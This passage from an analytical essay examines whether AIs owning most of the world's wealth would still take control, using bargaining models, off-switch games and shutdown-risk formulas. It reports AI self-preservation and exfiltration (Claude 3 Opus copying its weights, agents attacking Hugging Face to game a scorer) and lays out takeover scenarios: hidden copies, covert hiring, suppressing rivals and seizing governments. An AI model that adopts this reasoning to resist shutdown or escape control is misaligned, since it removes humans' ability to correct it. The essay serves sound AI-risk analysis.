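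How bad a small share would be for humans depends on when the two sides make the deal. If humans had only 0.2% of today's wealth, most of them would probably starve. But in the earlier growth example, total wealth grows about 800-fold in 43 years, and 0.2% of that would be 1.6 times the world's entire starting wealth. The critic doubts that the supply of food and raw materials could grow nearly as fast. The worst time for humans to negotiate would be early on, if an AI could already win with little loss and the economy had not yet grown.

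Humans could get better terms by making war more expensive for the AI. In the table, an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning would let them keep up to 3.1% if the war cost it 3%, but only 0.2% if the war cost it 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Humans could manage without those chips more easily than an AI could, because most ordinary computing uses simpler ones. The critic is sceptical of such threats and thinks even every nuclear weapon on Earth would not do enough damage once the AI had spread widely. An AI that knew about the chip system could also stockpile chips before making its demands.

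### Disagreement about who would win

A bargaining range exists only if the two sides roughly agree about their chances. Suppose the AI still believes it has a 95% chance of winning and demands 92% of the total. Humans believe their chance is 30%, not 5%, and expect war to cost them 10% of the total, so they demand at least 20%. The demands add up to 112%, so no division can satisfy both. At least one side is wrong about its chances, but they may have to fight to find out which.

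Goldstein thinks this kind of mistake is particularly likely between humans and AIs. Nobody can work out the chance of winning a war from scores on tests of AI ability. Countries that have fought before can look at how earlier battles went, but humans and AIs have no such record. Nobody knows who would win a struggle for control of the internet, and biological weapons would be useless against software. Humans and AIs might also reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

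He expects humans to be overconfident as well. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may assume they are certain to win and see no need to negotiate. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and bluffs are hard to detect when so little is known about AI abilities.

Barnett's critic suggests that the AI could remove the uncertainty by demonstrating what it can do. This might work for skills it can show harmlessly, such as finding flaws in security software. But a convincing demonstration of a new plague would kill people, and revealing a secret weapon would give humans time to prepare a defence. Goldstein recommends war games and better measurement of the abilities that matter in war, so that humans at least have a realistic idea of their chances.

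If humans owned 1% of the world's wealth and AIs ran the factories and the armies, humans would find it harder to believe they had a 30% chance of winning a war. They might still overestimate how well a hidden off-switch would work, and the AI might underestimate it. If war would cost the two sides together only 0.2% of the total wealth, a disagreement of half a percentage point about the humans' chance of winning could prevent a deal.

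### How growing power undoes a deal

Even if both sides know exactly how strong each one is, a deal can fail because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Goldstein thinks it is especially serious with AI, because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger.

In an invented case, humans and an AI are dividing ten years of the world's income, with each year's income counted as 1. This year each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the winner would keep the income for all ten years. War would cost each side 0.5.

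1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to each side.
2. An equal split for all ten years is worth 5 to each, so both prefer it to war.
3. After the first year, the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, and war would cost it only 3% of the remaining income. It can then insist on 92% of the last nine years, which leaves humans at most 8% of 9, or 0.72.
4. Humans can see this coming. Even if the AI gave them the whole of the first year's income, they would end up with no more than 1.72.
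5. Fighting now is worth 4.5 to them, so they attack in the first year. The AI can see this coming too, and it may try to strike first.

Both sides would have been better off with the equal split. The AI would be willing to promise to keep to it, but nothing would enforce the promise in the second year.

Bargaining is less likely to fail if power shifts more slowly. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 55%, and war still cost each side 5% of the income at stake, even the worst deal humans would accept for the last nine years would give them 40% of the income, or 3.6 years' worth. The AI could make up the difference by giving them nearly all of the first year's income, for a total of up to 4.6 years' worth. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational sides can often avoid war when power shifts gradually.

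He gives three reasons to expect large or sudden shifts. AI systems have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. And AIs may increasingly help build better AIs, which could speed up progress further. Countries have attacked before to prevent such shifts. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

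Some agreements would themselves shift power between the two sides. If humans let an AI improve itself, it would be stronger in the next negotiation, and if it accepted an off-switch, it would be weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a little of it would still shift power a little. He recommends limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Such limits would help, but an already powerful AI might refuse them for the same reason it would refuse an off-switch.

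Commitment problems are most likely to cause a war while humans still have a good chance of winning. By the time humans hold 1% of the world's wealth and have almost no chance, they have little to gain from attacking early, but they would still have no guarantee that the AI would keep its word. An AI that let them keep 8% when it had a 95% chance of winning could later demand everything above 0.2%, once its chance was 99.9% and the cost of war was 0.1%.

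### Keeping a fight small

Sides that fail to avoid a war may still limit it. In the Korean War, the United States and China fought each other, but neither tried to conquer the other's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such limits depend on focal points, lines so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them even without an agreement. Examples are coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

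Goldstein describes the choice with a small game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit their fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its fighting, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, it makes sense for a side to limit its fighting only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

A war with AIs would lack many of the usual focal points. Human armies sometimes spare enemy civilians so that the enemy will spare theirs, but AIs may have no civilians or cities. Their data centres might be inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing one another. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides have a border to respect. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a price list for acts of war, which in this case might match each human city with a particular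 cluster of computers.

A lack of focal points would make a war worse, but it wouldn't necessarily make one more likely. In Fearon's model, a more destructive war gives both sides more reason to make a deal. If an AI expected that stealing one human mine would start an unlimited war, it would have less reason to steal the mine. The danger is greater if the AI wrongly believes the fight will stay small.

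### When one side is vastly stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. The losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and he says that strategic models don't apply to people stepping on anthills. If an AI had a 99.999% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.001% of the total by fighting, it would let humans keep no more than 0.002%. The model therefore gives little reassurance about a superintelligence, unless humans could still do it serious damage.

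Saklakov asks what humans would do if they expected an attack. In his game, humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain by fighting humans who trust it, the humans try to shut it down and the two sides end up in conflict. The same happens if the AI would break even, so peace can last only if fighting would leave the AI worse off than cooperating.

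Even then, peace is possible but not certain, because humans might still strike if they wrongly believed that the AI would gain from an attack. Saklakov adds that checking the incentives of a very complex AI may be impossible in practice, since finding such a system's best plan can take an enormous amount of computation.

The game leaves out bargaining. Its humans can only trust the AI or attack it, but real humans could also offer concessions until the AI had more to lose than to gain by fighting. Saklakov argues for his condition only informally, but it fits well with Barnett's view. If a rich AI would lose by attacking poor humans, the humans would have no need to strike first, provided they knew this.

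### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI is misaligned, the company would usually gain by replacing it with one that serves the company better. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and if it does, the police and courts will side with the company. The following payoffs represent this situation.

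| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. If they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true of humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It depends on the ranking of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, and that ranking reflects an assumption that attacking is better than being attacked.

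Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a basic right not to be deleted. Humans could still make an AI work for them, and the payoffs might then be 1,500 for an AI that obeys and 3,500 for humans. Both sides prefer this outcome, since the AI would get 1,000 by rebelling and humans would get 3,000 by leaving it alone.

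But this arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so no division would work. Any gain for the AI would also be a loss for humans, which gives the AI reason to doubt that humans would keep their promise.

A contract in which each side promised not to attack would fail too, because after a successful takeover there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, which are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need the right to own property, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who harmed it.

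In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a one-sided attack. As long as both sides expect to keep trading, neither has a reason to attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades, which is too optimistic. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, that threshold equals a yearly discount factor of about 0.80. An AI whose investments grow by 30% a year has a factor of about 0.77, so it would attack. With ten trades a day, the same AI would much prefer to keep trading. The choice depends on how much the trade is worth each year compared with what the AI could seize.

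The solution also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour lost all its value, trade would protect people only until AIs had bought the resources they wanted. They expect comparative advantage to preserve some of that value for a long time, but cheap enough machines could still make human work worth less than the cost of supporting the workers. Barnett's argument doesn't depend on human labour keeping its value.

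As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein note that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results concern people with similar abilities and needs, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could easily replace its trading partners.

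### Whether either side would trust the other

Contract rights would not remove the danger completely. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. If peaceful trade were worth 10,000 to the AI, it would attack only if it thought the chance of a human attack was above 83%. If trade were worth 5,100, it would attack if it thought the chance was above about 9%.

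Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while humans can still force AIs to work for nothing. Humans would be giving up free labour, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise made under threat. If early AIs turned out to be dangerous anyway, Salib and Goldstein expect that people would quickly agree to take the rights away. They may be right, but if rights can be withdrawn that quickly, AIs have a reason not to rely on them.

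Goldstein also suggests giving AIs political rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of forming their own state. This suggestion, Assadi's proposal to give AIs property, and Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to pay misaligned AIs all depend on AIs trusting humans to pay what they owe and respect AIs' rights after the danger has passed. Dhoot and colleagues' experiments with imaginary money don't show whether an AI would accept a real offer or keep its side of a deal.

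### Whether the AIs' wealth could pay for a takeover

One objection to all these proposals is that AIs could spend their money on weapons, political influence or research into making themselves stronger. Salib and Goldstein answer that the danger depends on how powerful the AI already is. Some extra money won't make an AI dangerous if humans can easily control it, and an AI that could easily defeat humans doesn't need the money. The AIs that matter are those in between, which could do great harm but might lose a war.

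In the model, an AI of this kind attacks if it has no rights, so giving it rights can at worst delay the war. Salib and Goldstein admit that the delay could leave humans worse off. The AI might use its earnings to become so strong that war carried almost no risk for it and it had nothing left to gain from trade. Humans would then be unable to beat it, though they might have won an earlier war.

Their answer depends heavily on the assumption that war is nearly certain without rights. Suppose it is certain, and humans would lose half the time. They would then have a 50% chance of defeat. If rights prevented the early war but left a 30% chance that the AI would become unbeatable and attack, they would clearly be worth granting. But if the chance of war without rights were only 50%, humans would have a 25% chance of defeat, and granting the rights would make things worse. (The percentages are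 invented.)

Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. It could also require them to record how they use their computing power. Penalties would have to be severe, because a violation that harmed nobody at the time might still help an AI become uncontrollable. A fine can deter only an AI that owns something, so Salib and Goldstein see property rights as the basis for any regulation of AIs.

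These duties would be easiest to enforce while AIs were still fairly poor. But Barnett's argument depends on AIs becoming very rich, and by then they might have more influence over the law than humans. They could also use their wealth to make war cheaper and their victory more likely, which would lower the share of wealth that humans could safely keep. If that share fell to 0.2%, as in the bottom row of the first table, humans with 1% would own five times the safe amount.

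## Reasons to take control that do not depend on human wealth

Barnett's last premise is that an AI would gain nothing it values from takeover except human property. If this is false, an AI might attack humans even if they owned almost nothing. Many coups have had little to do with wealth. Officers have seized power to avoid arrest, for example, or to keep a party they hated out of office. AIs already break rules for reasons other than wealth. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that their main aim was to learn how an automated scorer would mark the test they were taking.

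### Avoiding shutdown or retraining

Switching off a rich AI stops it from using its wealth. Retraining can be just as bad from the AI's point of view. If a developer changes the AI's goal from calculating digits of pi to curing diseases, the AI still exists and may keep its money, but it will no longer spend any of it on calculating pi.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that can disable its off switch before a human presses it. A robot that is unsure what it ought to do, and treats the human's decision as guidance, has good reason to leave the switch working. An AI that is certain it wants digits of pi has no such reason, because it learns nothing about pi from a human's decision to switch it off.

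The threshold formula can include this danger. (The extension is another illustration with invented figures.) Let q be the chance that humans later shut down the AI or seize its wealth, even though it has stayed within the law. By staying within the law it can then expect to keep only (1 − q)(1 − h), so takeover pays when

p(1 − d) > (1 − q)(1 − h)

Suppose again that the AI has a 99% chance of winning, the fight destroys 2% of the world's wealth and humans own 1%. An attack is worth 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. If q is 0, peace is worth 0.99, so the AI doesn't attack. If q is 5%, peace is worth 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the AI attacks.

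| Human share | Chance of shutdown or seizure above which takeover pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | none needed |
| 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 0% | 3% |

Once humans own only 1% of the world's wealth, making them poorer does little to remove an AI's motive to take control to avoid being shut down. Even if humans owned nothing, a chance of shutdown just over 3% would be enough to make takeover worthwhile for the AI. Making humans poorer would help more if it also made them less able to shut the AI down, but shutting it down doesn't take much money.

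The chance of shutdown, q, covers the whole period the AI plans for, so small yearly risks add up. If the chance is 0.1% each year, the total passes 2% in just over 20 years and reaches about 63% over a thousand years. A late shutdown would matter less to an AI that had already spent most of its wealth on its goal, and the yearly risk might fall as people got used to AIs. Still, to decide against taking control, a very patient AI would need to be extremely confident that humans would not shut it down.

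In Saklakov's model, an impatient AI has much less reason to take over. The patient AI described earlier would give up about 49 periods' reward to end a 1% risk of shutdown per period, but one with a discount factor of 0.9 would give up only about 3.7 to end a 10% risk. An AI in the model earns nothing during the period in which it takes over, and that loss alone would keep one with a discount factor of 0.5 from seizing control, even to end a 50% risk. But the model assumes takeovers always succeed, so it leaves out the risk of failure, which does most to deter a rich AI.

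An off switch can also protect humans, because it lowers the AI's chance of winning a fight. Suppose a hidden switch lowers that chance from 99% to 95%, which makes an attack worth 0.931 to the AI. If there is only a 1% chance that humans would use the switch on a law-abiding AI, peace is worth 0.98, so the AI does not attack. If there is a 10% chance, peace is worth only 0.891, so the AI attacks anyway.

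The switch is therefore a good deterrent only if the AI trusts humans not to use it without provocation. But people want an off switch largely so they can stop an AI with bad goals before it does anything terrible.

### Whether the law could make an AI feel safe

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya says the primary reason for a superintelligence to take over is that humans can turn it off. She proposes making it a crime to delete such an AI, giving it ownership of its weights and the computers it needs, and forbidding people to alter it without its consent. Property rights alone wouldn't be enough, since an AI could still lose its goal while keeping its money.

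In terms of the formula, Sekatskaya wants the law to lower q. With q close to zero, Barnett's argument would work again. But humans would have to give up the power to correct an AI they had built badly, and the AI would have to trust the law to last.

Her evidence that AIs already resist being changed includes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus. In one set-up, the model tried to copy its weights out of the company's control between 35% and 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about new training. In another part of the study, it wrote that open disagreement might lead Anthropic to retrain it and change its values.

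The model owned nothing and had no property to gain, so its copying of the file is some evidence of a motive separate from wealth. However, the researchers had given it the opportunity, and copying a file is a far smaller act than taking over the world.

An AI might have a high q even if it behaves well. If another AI tried to take over and failed, frightened people might shut down AIs that had done nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AI will try and fail, and that people would respond by switching off half of all AIs. That adds 5 percentage points to every other AI's risk of being shut down, which is more than enough to make takeover worthwhile in the 1% example.

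Sekatskaya expects AIs with legal rights to help humans suppress any AI that attempts takeover, and the risk of a backlash gives them another reason to help. That risk could also lead an AI to attack early, before another AI's failed attempt made humans more vigilant. An AI that survived its own failed attempt would presumably face a higher q than before, and so have more reason to try again.

### Getting out of human reach

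Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would want to end humans' ability to interfere with it, almost whatever its goals were. In their scenario, it would avoid alarming anyone while it got a copy of itself running where its developers couldn't see it, and it might hide another copy in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It would hire people for small jobs, without letting them know about one another, until it had its own factories and supply chains. Finally, it would make sure that nobody could set off nuclear weapons near its factories or do it other serious harm.

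They also expect the AI to prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week leaves less time for something to go wrong than one that takes a century. To reduce the same risk, it would prefer plans in which nobody else makes important decisions.

Human property plays almost no part in this story. But some of the steps would make the AI safer without a takeover. An AI with hidden copies is very hard to shut down, so it might have little reason to take over. Its wealth would be harder to hide than its copies. A government that couldn't find every copy could still seize the AI's mines and power stations, so an AI that owned 99% of the world would still have a lot to fear from humans who could enforce their laws.

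Yudkowsky and Soares also move quickly from what an AI would like to what it would probably do, and Thorstad and Gallow question that step. If an AI already owned nearly everything and had a 1% chance of losing it by attacking, it would first have to decide whether human interference was the larger risk.

### Stopping humans from building a rival

*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason for an AI to fear humans. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to threaten the first even if humans alone could not. The post suggests that killing everyone would probably be easier than protecting every factory and data centre from whatever people built next.

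A rival could leave an AI worse off even without attacking it. For an AI with a linear goal, a 4% chance that humans will build a rival that ends up with half of everything is as bad as a 2% chance of shutdown. In the 1% example, takeover becomes worthwhile at that level of risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI doesn't control the deadline, so it might have to act before it is ready. This is a problem for Barnett's argument, which relies on AIs having time to get rich. An AI that expected humans to build something stronger within two years couldn't wait the nearly 38 years that getting rich takes in the earlier growth example.

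AIs might take control to stop humans from building new superintelligences. A smaller human share of wealth would weaken this motive only if superintelligence stayed expensive to build. Humans with 1% of a much larger economy could still pay for very large projects, and the necessary computing would probably be cheaper by then. But they would need advanced chips, and AIs that owned the chip factories could refuse to sell them any. AIs could also lobby for a ban on new superintelligences, which many people would gladly support. For AIs that already own nearly everything, these measures would probably be much cheaper than a war.

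Getting rid of humans also wouldn't stop other AIs from building rivals, and AIs with 99% of the world's wealth could do that more easily than humans could. The motive to prevent rivals is therefore strongest for a single AI, or for a group of AIs that have agreed to divide everything among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the members of such a group wouldn't want to divide it all again with a newcomer. Humans might then be the only ones outside the agreement who could create a new AI.

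### Controlling laws and armies

AIs could own 99% of all wealth without making the laws. If humans still elected the legislature and commanded the army, they could tax the AIs as heavily as they liked. An AI with a linear goal would find losing 2% of its wealth for certain as bad as a 2% chance of losing everything. In the 1% example, takeover would therefore be worthwhile if taxes were going to take more than 2% of the AI's wealth. A tax of 0.5% a year would do that in just over four years.

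A smaller human share could make this motive stronger. When humans own half of the world's wealth, a tax that takes 1% of what AIs own makes humans 1% richer. When humans own only 1%, the same tax almost doubles their wealth, so they have far more reason to vote for it. Proposals to pay everyone a basic income from AI profits would need a similar tax. AIs might accept a moderate tax if they expected to lose less from it than from a war and trusted voters not to keep raising it.

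Poor humans also might not keep control of governments for long. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments respond to people partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, and soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders. If AIs produced the tax revenue and did these jobs, governments would have less reason to do what people wanted. They compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Voters who owned 1% of the wealth might no longer be able to get a tax on AIs passed or enforced.

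In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson expects AI to let fewer people run larger companies and government departments. He is concerned with power among humans, but an AI trying to control a government would also benefit, because it would have fewer officials to win over and fewer who could refuse to cooperate.

Rich AIs might not need force to get the laws they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. AIs with 99% of the world's wealth could lobby on a far larger scale. AIs probably have the strongest motive to seize political control when they are rich enough to be worth taxing but humans still have an army that can make them pay.

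### Deciding how everything is used

An AI might also want to control the resources that other AIs own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with open-ended goals would like to share the universe with as few others as possible, ideally none. The size of the human share would make almost no difference to such an AI, as with the lone attacker in the earlier examples. If the other AIs weren't strong enough to deter it, humans could lose everything in a war fought mainly over the other AIs' resources.

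AIs acting together could have a similar reason to take control if the law covered things that nobody owned yet. Suppose humans own almost nothing, but the law sets aside half the galaxies within reach as a nature reserve. If nearly everything the AIs could ever use is in the reachable galaxies, obeying the law leaves them with about half of it. If takeover did 2% damage, they would expect to gain from it at any chance of winning above about 51%.

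Some goals require more than owning most things. An AI that wants to wipe out a computer virus fails if the virus survives on a single human laptop, so access to the last 1% of computers could be worth as much to it as access to all the rest. Barnett's premise that the gain from takeover is proportional to the human share of wealth is false for such a goal. Humans who still had computers could become much poorer without becoming any safer from this AI.

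### Harm without theft

An AI could also kill people without wanting anything they own. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the example of an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and leaves the Earth to freeze.

The post adds that living things contain energy too. The author roughly estimates that burning all the living things on a square metre of ground would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could get the same energy by collecting sunlight for ten days, so this seems a poor reason to start a war, though it might be reason enough for an AI that nobody could resist.

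In an exchange with Barnett, a critic imagined AIs that bribe politicians to legalize heat pollution and then cover the ocean floor with factories until the seas boil. Barnett replied that this would be both unlawful and violent, so it was the kind of scenario he meant to argue against. The critic then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying and pointed out that people don't call coal companies violent, although their pollution melts ice caps and causes floods.

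This change to the example matters for Barnett's argument because the AIs build factories for their output, which doesn't shrink when humans own less. They would face consequences for the pollution only if people could sue, vote for limits or fight back. Poorer humans would probably find all of these harder, so in this case a small human share of wealth makes people less safe.

### Losing control lawfully

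Barnett says his argument doesn't address a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand control to AIs over time. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about something close to this. They argue that humanity could lose control without any AI planning it, because companies that let AIs make their decisions would outcompete those that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from other governments.

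In the worst case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked very rich. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing could become unaffordable even while entertainment was nearly free.

The growth example shows how this could happen to people who are eight times as rich as they were at the start. If they own 1% of all wealth and put the same share of it into land as AIs do, they end up with 1% of the world's land, or about 1.5 million square kilometres. That is about a quarter of the land needed to house everyone at the density of Bangladesh, not counting land for growing food. To have enough land, people would have to put a much larger share of their wealth into it than AIs did, or keep the land they already had and refuse every offer.

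Governments could help by taxing AIs and giving people the money. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. If the state stopped serving their interests, they would have little power to change it.

AIs that gained control in this way would have less and less reason to seize it, since humans would gradually lose the power to shut them down or take their wealth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Progress might be interrupted, because people who could no longer afford somewhere to live might vote to close data centres, and some might attack them. If they succeeded, humans could keep control for longer. But the attempt would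 also raise q, and AIs that had been content to wait might then take control by force.
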